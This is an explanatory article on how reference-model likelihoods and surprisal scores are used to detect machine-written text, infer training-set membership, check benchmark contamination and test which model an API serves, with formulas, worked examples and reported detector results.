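# Reference-model likelihoods in AI auditing

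## What is a reference-model likelihood, and what do auditors ask of it?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots write by drawing from those probabilities. The same program can also compute the probability of a text that already exists. When an auditor trusts the model and can run it, the model is a reference model, and the probability it assigns to the text is a reference-model likelihood.

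Auditors use reference-model likelihoods for four purposes. The first is machine-text detection, for a teacher or an editor who may want to know whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The second is membership inference, for a publisher who may want to know whether a company trained a model on its articles. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (Sun and Cai, 2026) cites The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft as an example. The third is checking for benchmark contamination. Anyone who compares models by their benchmark scores needs to know whether the test questions were in the training data, because exposure can raise a score without any gain in ability. The fourth is model-identity testing, for a customer who pays for a named model and may suspect that the provider answers some requests with a cheaper one.

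### From tokens to a likelihood

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. To generate text, a service draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. To score existing text, the auditor feeds it in unchanged and records, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

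Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the tokens of a text and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability of the token at position $t$ given everything before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these values. For a text of a few hundred tokens that product is minute, so auditors add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

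The surprisal of a token is its negative log probability, $s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. A token that was certain to appear has surprisal 0, and surprisal rises as the probability falls. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces the definition to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. Surprisal is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2, and one nat equals 1.443 bits. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) puts the average English word at 7.31 nats when the only information is how common the word is. Context lowers this figure, and a good language model uses context to lower it substantially.

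Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a series of fair coin tosses. Papers variously report log-likelihood, perplexity, cross-entropy or "loss", which for a text of known length are the same measurement on different scales.

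### Standardized surprisal

A raw likelihood mostly reflects how ordinary a text is. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes a search for memorized passages in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The texts with very high likelihood included the numbers from 1 to 100 and phrases that GPT-2 had not memorized but repeated over and over. An auditor therefore needs to know how much surprisal to expect at each position before deciding that a text has too much or too little.

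The model's own probabilities supply that expectation. The entropy at a position is the average surprisal over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, each weighted by its probability:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Halfway through a count from 1 to 100 the entropy is close to zero, and at the start of a new sentence it is high. The variance $\sigma_t^2$ of the surprisal under the same probabilities measures how far a single token typically strays from the average. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for checking which model a service runs, combines these quantities into one score for a whole text:

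$$z = \frac{\sum_{t} (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t} \sigma_t^2}}$$

The standardized surprisal, z, is the total surprisal minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. If every token is drawn from the model's probabilities, z roughly follows a standard normal curve, so it averages 0 and exceeds 3 in about one text in 740. A positive z means the text contains more improbable tokens than the model's own output would, and a negative z means it contains fewer.

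*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) computes a "conditional probability curvature", which equals −z when the same model is used for sampling and scoring. The membership score Min-K%++ instead standardizes each token's log-probability separately, then averages the lowest values (formula as given in *Gap-K%*, 2026).

### Null hypotheses and errors

Each audit tests a null hypothesis, such as that a person wrote an essay or that a book was not in the training data. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the score passes a chosen cut-off. The false positive rate is the share of true null hypotheses that the test rejects. Power, which detection papers call recall or true positive rate, is the share of false null hypotheses that it rejects. A stricter cut-off lowers both. AUROC summarizes performance across all cut-offs as the chance that a random case where the null hypothesis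 is false scores above a random case where it is true. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

AUROC is convenient but can mislead. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested a simple attack on an image classifier that labels an example a member of the training set when the model's loss on it is low. The attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They also describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its AUROC is only about 0.51, even though it completely breaches the privacy of the people it identifies. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, accordingly report their detector's power at a false positive rate of 0.01%,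 because they consider falsely accusing a human writer the worst harm. When power is low, however, an audit can miss real contamination. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that a finding of "no evidence" can come from a clean benchmark or a weak audit, and that nobody can tell which without knowing the audit's power.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Carlini and colleagues take as their starting point, shows that the most powerful test at a given false positive rate applies a cut-off to the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observation under the guilty hypothesis divided by its probability under the innocent one. Auditors cannot compute it in practice, because that would require, for instance, the true probability of a passage in human writing, which no one knows. They use other scores as substitutes. *Machine Text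 Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2026) proves under idealized assumptions that detection and membership inference target the same ratio.

### One hundred tokens, three verdicts

In a simple example, a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at every position. Their surprisals are 0.357, 1.609 and 2.303 nats. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.802 nats, and the standard deviation is 0.703 nats per token. Over 100 positions, the expected total is therefore 80.2 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.703 × √100 = 7.03 nats.

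Now score three texts of 100 tokens each.

| Text | Count of a / b / c | Total surprisal (nats) | Perplexity | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 70 / 20 / 10 | 80.2 | 2.23 | 0.0 |
| Surprising | 55 / 25 / 20 | 105.9 | 2.88 | +3.7 |
| Predictable | 85 / 10 / 5 | 57.9 | 1.78 | −3.2 |

A detector in the style of Fast-DetectGPT classifies the predictable text as machine-written and the surprising text as human-written. Bao and colleagues report curvatures of around 3 for machine passages and close to 0 for human ones. The predictable text has a curvature of 3.2, and the surprising text has a curvature of −3.7.

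Suppose instead that auditors want to know which text the three-token model itself saw in training. Training raises the probability of the training texts, so low surprisal is again evidence of training, and the predictable text is again the most likely candidate. The choice of formula doesn't change this result. Min-K%, the predecessor of Min-K%++, averages the log probabilities of only the least probable tokens. With the lowest 20%, the predictable text scores highest at −1.47, followed by the typical one at −1.96 and the surprising one at −2.30.

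The identity test in *API-TAIL* uses the other end of the scale. It counts responses with z above 3 as foreign, because text from a different model tends to contain tokens to which the claimed model assigns low probability in context. The test ignores low values, so it does not count predictable text.

So a z of −3.2 can support the conclusion that a machine wrote the text or that a model trained on it, and a check of model identity would not flag the score. An auditor cannot tell from the number alone which explanation is right. This confusion also occurs outside toy examples. Koike and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Naseh and Mireshghallah in which membership tests often misclassified machine-generated text as training data.

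The detector passes the typical text as human, even though its token counts are exactly what one would expect from the model's own output. Bao and colleagues attribute their result to machines favoring probable tokens while people choose words for their meaning. But when the scoring model and the generator are the same, and the generator draws from the full set of probabilities, z has to average about 0. A curvature of 3 therefore implies that the generator picked probable tokens more often than sampling from the scoring model's probabilities would. This happens when the service cuts off improbable tokens or lowers the temperature (a setting that sharpens the probabilities before each draw), or when the two models differ.

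The size of z also grows with the square root of the text's length. At 20 tokens, with the same proportions, the surprising text has a z of only 1.6 and the predictable one −1.4, and neither would attract attention. At 400 tokens, the figures are 7.3 and −6.3. This is one reason Fast-DetectGPT becomes more accurate as passages get longer.

### The four audits compared

| | Machine-text detection | Membership inference | Benchmark contamination | Model-identity test |
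|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text scored | A document of unknown authorship | A document that may be in the training data | The items of a benchmark | Responses from a service |
| Model that scores it | A reference model | The audited model | The audited model | A reference model: the auditor's own copy of the claimed model |
| Null hypothesis | A person wrote the text | The document was not in the training data | No item was in the training data | The service runs the claimed model, under some legitimate settings |
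| Score compared with | The surprisal expected at the same positions, from one model or a scoring pair | A reference model's score for the same document, or the audited model's own expectation | Scores on similar items that the model has not seen | The expected surprisal, then the number of outliers from honest copies |
| Tail that counts as evidence | Low surprisal | Low surprisal | Low surprisal | High surprisal |
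| Verdict concerns | One text | One text | Many items together | Many responses together |

The trusted model has a different role in each of these. In machine-text detection, it stands in for a generator that the auditor usually cannot identify. Bao and colleagues scored ChatGPT and GPT-4 passages with much smaller open models, assuming that all language models share certain traits because they learn from similar human writing. In an identity test, the trusted model is the standard, and any departure from it that an honest provider's settings cannot explain is evidence against the provider.

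In membership inference, auditors score a text with the audited model and use the reference model only to correct for how predictable the text is anyway. If a predictable text has a total surprisal of 57.9 nats under the audited model and 80.2 nats under a reference model that was not trained on it, the gap of 22.3 nats means the audited model gives the text more than four billion times the probability. If the reference model also gives 57.9 nats, there is no gap and so no evidence of membership, because the text is just easy to predict. Even a large gap does not prove membership, because a stronger model will give most human writing a higher probability than a weaker one does.

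Benchmark audits often use other data, instead of a reference model, to make the correction. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) compare a suspect set of about 1,000 sequences with unpublished text from the same source, and use a t-test to decide whether the two differ. Comparisons with a reference model are only some of the many scores they combine. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) summarizes this method and two alternatives. One trains a small model to write synthetic text in place of the unseen data that auditors lack. The other, CoDeC, measures how the audited model's confidence changes when the prompt includes other examples from the same dataset.

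The null hypotheses also differ. In detection, the model is fixed and the source of the text is uncertain. Membership inference starts from a fixed text, and the uncertainty is whether the model's training run included it. Shihab and colleagues treat contamination as a matter of degree, testing the null hypothesis that the exposed fraction of the benchmark is zero against the alternative that it is any fraction above zero. An identity test has the broadest null hypothesis because it has to cover every way an honest provider might serve the model.

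Auditors can use weaker evidence when they judge many texts together than when they judge one. A student may be accused on the basis of a single essay, whereas a contamination audit can use evidence too weak to show that any single item is contaminated, because small differences add up over a large benchmark. *API-TAIL* collects about 200 responses and flags the service only if the number of outliers exceeds a limit, which was between 5 and 8 in its four test settings. If honest responses followed the normal curve exactly, a limit of 1 would have been enough to keep false alarms under 5%. The higher limits reflect how far even honest deployments depart from that curve, which is why the method sets its limit by simulation.

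### What access each audit needs

An auditor may have the text that a system returns, the probabilities it assigns to tokens, or the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with the hardware run it. Papers label these levels of access inconsistently, so it is safer to state what the auditor receives. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* uses "black-box" for access to token probabilities without weights, Maini and colleagues call the same access "gray-box", and Koike and colleagues define their "white-box" setting by access to token probability distributions.

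Machine-text detection needs only the text from the suspect side, which is less than other audits need. The auditor supplies the reference model and so has its weights. But the auditor usually doesn't have the prompt, which makes detection harder, because a passage that follows naturally from an odd request can have high surprisal when scored without that request. An identity auditor doesn't have this problem because they wrote the prompts.

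Membership inference needs the audited model's token probabilities for a text that the auditor supplies. In 2020 *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* called this assumption highly realistic, citing GPT-3's public interface, but it is less safe now. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return any log probabilities, and then only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens at each position. These values also describe text the service has just generated. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed services expose log probabilities for generated tokens but give no scores for a target text, such as a disputed book chapter. Maini and colleagues propose that a neutral arbiter, such as a law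 enforcement agency, obtain the loss values that the book's author cannot. A membership audit of a closed model may therefore depend on the company's cooperation or on legal compulsion. Contamination audits that rely on likelihoods face the same obstacle, although the framework of Shihab and colleagues also accepts plain answers as evidence.

The identity test in *API-TAIL* needs only text from the service but the full weights of the claimed model. It therefore suits open-weight models such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which the paper tests, but outsiders cannot use it to audit a model whose weights are secret. Log probabilities from another provider's interface would be a poor replacement for the weights. When *API-TAIL* restricted scoring to the 20 most probable tokens, power on long responses from Qwen fell from 0.69 to 0.08, because the tokens that reveal a different model are mostly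 improbable and fall outside the top 20. A customer without the weights can still check whether a service has changed. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly request a single token from an endpoint and test whether its average log probabilities have shifted, using a statistical test because the values fluctuate between identical requests. The method can also detect that two services differ, but it cannot establish that the original model was the advertised one.

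Access also limits which scores an auditor can compute. A total loss is enough for perplexity and for a comparison with a reference model, while Min-K% requires the log probability of each token. Standardized surprisal also requires the probabilities of the tokens that did not appear, because it uses entropy and variance.

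## Was this text written by a machine?

A detector that relies on a reference model usually has neither the prompt nor the model that wrote the text. Researchers have proposed a series of scores for this situation, each with a different standard for when a token's probability is suspiciously high.

### Probability and rank

The simplest score is the mean log probability of the tokens, and a high value counts as evidence that a machine wrote the text. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) explain in *GLTR* that most text generators choose from the most probable tokens because fluent output seems to require it.

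But the same probability can mean different things. A token with a probability of 0.1 may be the model's first choice at the start of a sentence, or a very odd choice halfway through a fixed phrase. GLTR, a tool for inspecting suspect text, therefore also uses the token's rank $r_t$, its place in the list of candidates sorted by probability. It colors words in the top 10 green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. Later papers turn rank into a single score by averaging its logarithm:

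$$\text{LogRank}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log r_t$$

Gehrmann and colleagues compared 150 machine-written articles, two-thirds of them from GPT-2, with 150 human texts. A simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.71 using average word probability and 0.87 using the share of words in each color band. The human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as the machine texts did.

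### Small rewrites

Probability and rank both depend on the subject of a text as well as its author. An essay on an obscure topic scores as surprising whoever wrote it. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, corrected for this by comparing a text with slightly altered versions of itself, which share its subject:

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\log p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

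Here $\tilde{x}$ is a rewrite of the text $x$. DetectGPT produces each rewrite by hiding random two-word spans until it has covered 15% of the words, then using T5, a model that fills gaps in text, to replace them. It makes about 100 rewrites, computes the log probability of every version, and subtracts the rewrites' average from the original's. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities.

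The idea is that a model's own wording sits near a local peak of its probability function, so most changes to the wording lower its probability. Human wording need not be near such a peak, so changes can raise or lower its probability. Mitchell and colleagues show that $d$ approximates the curvature of the log probability around the text, which is why later scores have "curvature" in their names.

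On news articles from five models, DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for mean log probability and 0.87 for LogRank. Its advantage was much smaller on fiction, where mean log probability reached 0.95. These results came from scoring each text with the model that had generated it. Accuracy fell when a different model did the scoring.

### One pass instead of a hundred

DetectGPT is slow because changing one word changes the context of every later word, so the model has to score each rewrite from the start. Bao and colleagues avoid this by leaving the text as it is. At each position, Fast-DetectGPT considers the other tokens that could have followed the actual preceding text. The model has already computed those probabilities in the course of scoring the original. With a scoring model $p$ and a second model $q$ that supplies the alternatives, the score is:

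$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \sum_{t}\sum_{v} q(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The term $\mu$ is the log probability that $p$ would give on average if $q$ had chosen every token, and $\sigma$ is the corresponding standard deviation. If $p$ and $q$ are the same model, $d$ is −z.

In a timing test on news articles, DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds and Fast-DetectGPT took 233. Fast-DetectGPT was also more accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.99 compared with 0.96 for DetectGPT when the model that generated the text also scored it. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which a substitute model had to score, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.93 and DetectGPT 0.72.

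With a single model, the numerator is the sum of two older scores, log-likelihood and entropy. In the same tests, log-likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.87 and entropy alone had 0.50, no better than chance, so entropy is useful only as a baseline for log-likelihood.

### The capybara problem

Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer introduces a "Dr. Capy Cosmos" who studies black holes. This is unsurprising given the request, but a detector has access only to the answer. The open model Falcon gave it a mean surprisal of 2.20 nats per token, well above the average for both human and machine text. A detector that used perplexity alone would therefore classify it as human-written. DetectGPT also misclassified it, giving it a score of 0.14, below the cut-off of 0.17.

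Their method, Binoculars, divides the surprisal of the text by a baseline called cross-perplexity:

$$B(x) = \frac{-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{-\sum_t \sum_v q(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

In the standard version, $p$ is Falcon-7B-Instruct and $q$ is Falcon-7B, the model it was tuned from. The denominator is the average surprisal under $p$ if the token at each position were sampled from $q$. The capybara text scored 0.73, which implies a baseline of about 3.0 nats per token. Its words were surprising, but less so than this baseline. Binoculars classifies any text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written, so it classified this one correctly.

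Hans and colleagues present Binoculars as a repair to plain perplexity. It differs less from Fast-DetectGPT, because its denominator is the same quantity as $-\mu$. Fast-DetectGPT subtracts this baseline and Binoculars divides by it, so with the same two models $B$ is below 1 exactly when the curvature is positive. The main practical difference is that a ratio does not grow with the length of the text, so it is easier to use one cut-off for short and long documents.

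The baseline can correct for a hidden prompt only where the models are uncertain about the next token. An improbable word still counts as evidence of human writing if the models gave a different one a high probability. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) put a generic instruction, "Make this text more formal and professional", in front of each text and measured how much this raised the log-likelihood. With each of three scoring models, the increase separated human from machine text better than the log-likelihood itself did, although the instruction was only a guess at the real prompt.

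### From ChatGPT to later models

In 2024, Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars detected over 90% of the news articles, stories and student essays written by ChatGPT, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. In a separate collection of answers to varied instructions, it detected 92% of the GPT-3 texts and 90% of the GPT-4 texts. It also classified a few famous documents written by people as machine-written, including the US Constitution.

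Detectors of this kind still do well on text from that period. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) scored answers from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B with small GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and reached an AUROC of about 0.91. They call the low perplexity of machine text an "inversion", but GLTR and its successors assume it.

On other models, even the direction can change. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested likelihood scores on three benchmarks of unedited text. Each cell below gives AUROC, then power at a 5% false positive rate.

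| Score | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.43 / 8.7% | 0.56 / 8.7% | 0.76 / 15.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.47 / 26.5% | 0.69 / 15.7% | 0.91 / 84.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.46 / 23.8% | 0.68 / 9.2% | 0.91 / 85.8% |
| CPD | 0.94 / 80.3% | 0.92 / 65.6% | 0.98 / 93.0% |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars used the same pair of Falcon models here, and their AUROCs differ by less than 0.01 on every benchmark, as their formulas would suggest. On GEN, both fall below 0.5, but this average combines very different results for different generators. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning almost every machine text was less probable than almost every human one. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.78. Reversing the score would make it work for GPT-OSS-20B but fail for GPT-OSS-120B, and an auditor doesn't know in advance which model wrote the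 text.

The last row is the score that Tang and colleagues propose, Context Perturbation Discrepancy. It corrects a limitation of all the earlier scores, which judge a token only in its full context. CPD scores each token twice with one model, first with all the preceding text and then with only the single token before it. The difference is the gain in log probability from the earlier context:

$$g_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$$

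CPD subtracts the gain the model expects at each position from the actual gain, adds up the differences and divides by their standard deviation. Machine text tends to gain more than expected. On GEN, the full-context part of the score had an AUROC of 0.42 by itself, while the single-token part reached 0.93 and the two together reached 0.95.

These results come from the developers' own tests, which used a fairly lenient false positive rate. CPD caught only 37% of GPT-OSS-20B's texts. When Tang and colleagues set a cut-off for 5% false positives on English text and applied it to Spanish, it flagged 11.8% of human writers. Still, CPD needs no training, and its results suggest the older scores fail partly because of the choice of baseline.

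### Scientific abstracts from 23 model versions

Some academic venues already screen submissions for machine-written text. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected 178 papers from its 2026 position-paper track without review after analyzing them with Pangram, a commercial detector. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, October 2026) measured how well such screening keeps working as models change.

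The human texts are 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. Twenty-three versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrote each one. Each model first reduced the abstract to bullet points, then expanded these into a new abstract of up to 250 words. Because the machine texts are rewrites of human work, the models had less freedom over the content than a model writing from a short request.

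Nakajima and Mizuno ran Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo-2.7B in both roles, and Binoculars with its standard Falcon pair. They set each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of 5,000 other human abstracts from the same journal. At these cut-offs, median power across the 23 versions was 4.3% for Fast-DetectGPT and 2.5% for Binoculars. The median AUROCs were 0.65 and 0.67, so neither detector would have worked well with a more lenient cut-off.

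The table shows the percentage of rewrites each detector caught. The last column gives the results for a classifier that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on rewrites from all 23 versions, also with a cut-off set for 1% false positives.

| Version | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.3 | 2.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.4 | 7.2 | 98.4 |
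| GPT-4o (Aug 2024) | 2.9 | 5.0 | 99.7 |
| GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | 8.5 | 9.4 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 95.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 2.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5 | 0.3 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.2 | 1.0 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 98.4 |
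| Llama 3.3 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 99.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.2 | 30.3 | 97.4 |
| Muse-Glimmer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.8 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 97.7 |

A detector that flagged abstracts at random would catch 1% of the rewrites at this setting. Binoculars caught less than 1% on nine versions, so it was more likely to flag a human abstract than a rewrite by GPT-5.

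Suppose a journal receives 1,000 abstracts, and a model has rewritten 200 of them. At its median power, Fast-DetectGPT would flag about 9 of the 200 rewrites and 8 of the 800 human abstracts, so nearly half of the flagged abstracts would be human-written.

Detection rates don't track the age of the model version, so newer models alone don't explain the misses. GPT-4 is the oldest version in the set, and both detectors caught only 0.1% of its rewrites. In the tests by Hans and colleagues, Binoculars caught 90% of GPT-4's answers. The two studies set their cut-offs differently, but the kind of text probably accounts for much of the gap. One likely reason is a version of the capybara problem, since the technical content comes from a human abstract that the detector never sees. Another is that abstracts follow strict conventions, which can make the human ones look predictable too.

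The study covers one journal and one language, and it includes no models from Anthropic or Google. It used the default scoring models for Binoculars and a single older model for Fast-DetectGPT. A different pair could change the numbers.

### Trained classifiers

The alternative is to train a neural network on many labeled examples of human and machine text. In 2023 this approach had no clear advantage on unfamiliar text. Mitchell and colleagues found that DetectGPT matched OpenAI's trained detector on output from two large models, with average AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.82, and that trained detectors failed altogether on German.

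More recent comparisons favor trained classifiers. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on text in eight languages from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best trained classifier averaged an F1 score of 91, compared with 54 for Binoculars and 41 for Fast-DetectGPT. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and a detector that labeled everything human would score about 33 on the paper's version. The trained classifiers had an advantage because they learned from the benchmark's own training set.

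Jiang and colleagues removed that advantage by training on one dataset and testing on two others, EvoBench and RAID. At a 5% false positive rate, a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa caught 63% of machine texts in EvoBench and 49% in RAID, while Binoculars caught 33% and 37%. Training did not always help, though. Of two other trained methods, RAIDAR did worse than Binoculars on both datasets, and ImBD caught 69% in EvoBench but only 23% in RAID.

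Nakajima and Mizuno's study shows that a trained detector can fail abruptly on a new model version. Their RoBERTa classifiers caught a median of 99.9% of rewrites when they were trained on the version being tested. When trained only on the same vendor's earlier versions, they still caught over 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

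The pooled classifier, trained on everything at once, still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 separate classifiers side by side caught 98.6% of them but falsely flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

Even so, a classifier trained on earlier versions caught more than Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars in both of its worst cases. The likelihood scores did better only when the classifier was badly out of date. A classifier trained on GPT-4 alone caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any version from GPT-5 onward, while Fast-DetectGPT caught 5.3% of GPT-5.1's, though neither result would be much use to a journal.

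### What likelihood scores still offer

A likelihood score needs no examples of machine text, so an auditor can apply it on the day a new model comes out, before anyone has collected output to train a detector on. The auditor still needs human texts of the right kind to set the cut-off, and cannot be sure that the score will work on the new model.

A detector can also combine training with likelihoods. Jiang and colleagues' method, SPADE, leaves the language model unchanged and learns two short prefixes, one that makes machine text more probable and one that makes human text more probable. A text's score is the difference between its log-likelihoods under the two prefixes, which estimates the log of the likelihood ratio that an ideal test would use. At a 5% false positive rate, SPADE caught 93% of machine texts in EvoBench and 84% in RAID.

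The other advantage is that readers can see which words raised the score and what the model expected in their place. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes such detectors more convincing to users. Hans and colleagues, however, say their own method does not explain why a given text was classified as it was. Trained detectors can also be easy to interpret. Baidya and colleagues built one from readable features, such as the density of stock AI phrases, and it matched their neural classifiers on familiar data.

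The best evidence that inspection helps comes from GLTR. Gehrmann and colleagues gave 35 students 90 seconds to decide which of five texts were real. The students were right 54% of the time without GLTR's colors and 72% with them. But the machine texts came from GPT-2 and a newspaper's automated reporting system. The colors help only if machines choose more predictable words than people do, and they would probably make GPT-OSS-20B's output look human-written.

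## Was this document in the training data?

At each training step, the training program computes the loss, which is the model's average surprisal on a batch of documents, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This makes the documents in that batch a little more probable under the model than they would otherwise have been. Membership inference tests for this difference after training.

Low surprisal alone is poor evidence that a model was trained on a document, because easy text, such as a standard software license, has low surprisal under any good model. An auditor needs to compare the document's surprisal with what it would have been if the model had not been trained on that document. The auditor can't measure this second value, and membership scores differ mainly in how they estimate it.

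### Correcting for easy text

The loss of model $M$ on document $x$, written $L(x; M)$, is the mean surprisal $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$. The simplest score is the uncorrected loss. For this score and the next five, a low value is evidence of membership.

The reference score subtracts the loss of a reference model $R$ that did not train on the document:

$$L(x; M) - L(x; R)$$

Ideally, $R$ was trained on the same kind of data as $M$ but not on the same documents. This is hard to arrange because most developers collect whatever they can from the web, so their datasets overlap.

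The zlib score uses a compression program in place of the second model. It divides the loss by the size of the compressed text in bytes:

$$\frac{L(x; M)}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

Repetitive text compresses to few bytes, which raises its score and makes it look less like a member. Some versions use total surprisal in the numerator, so that longer documents don't score lower simply because they compress to more bytes.

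Min-K% averages over $S_k$, the $k$% of tokens with the highest surprisal:

$$\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{t \in S_k} s_t$$

The assumption is that an unseen document contains more very improbable tokens than a member does. Min-K%++ standardizes each token before averaging, and $S'_k$ is the $k$% with the highest standardized values:

$$\frac{1}{|S'_k|}\sum_{t \in S'_k} \frac{s_t - H_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The neighborhood score compares the document with $m$ slightly altered copies $\tilde{x}_i$, as DetectGPT does:

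$$L(x; M) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\tilde{x}_i; M)$$

All of these are indirect estimates. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, measures the effect of training on the document directly. The auditor trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of documents, so that about half of the models have seen any given document. The auditor then computes the document's loss under every model and fits one normal curve to the losses from models that trained on it and another to the rest. The score is the height of the first curve at the audited model's loss, divided by the height of the second:

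$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(L(x; M))}{p_{\text{out}}(L(x; M))}$$

The strength of the evidence depends as much on the spread of the losses as on the average effect of training. Suppose a document's loss averages 2.98 nats under models that trained on it and 3.00 under models that did not, and the audited model's loss is 2.98. With a standard deviation of 0.01 in each group, the likelihood ratio is 7.4 in favor of membership. With a standard deviation of 0.04, it is only 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

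An "offline" version of LiRA, which takes less compute, uses only models that did not train on the document. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) point out that if this version uses one such model and assumes the same spread for every document, it ranks documents exactly as the reference score does. Sun and Cai instead fit a regression to the whole array of token likelihoods.

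### Near-chance results and blind classifiers

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five of these scores, all except Min-K%++ and LiRA. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public dataset, the Pile, and took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. On a sample of the whole Pile, the reference score reached an AUROC of 0.558 for the largest model (12 billion parameters), and the other four scores reached between 0.511 and 0.521. Among the seven individual sources they tested, only code from GitHub gave an AUROC above 0.6.

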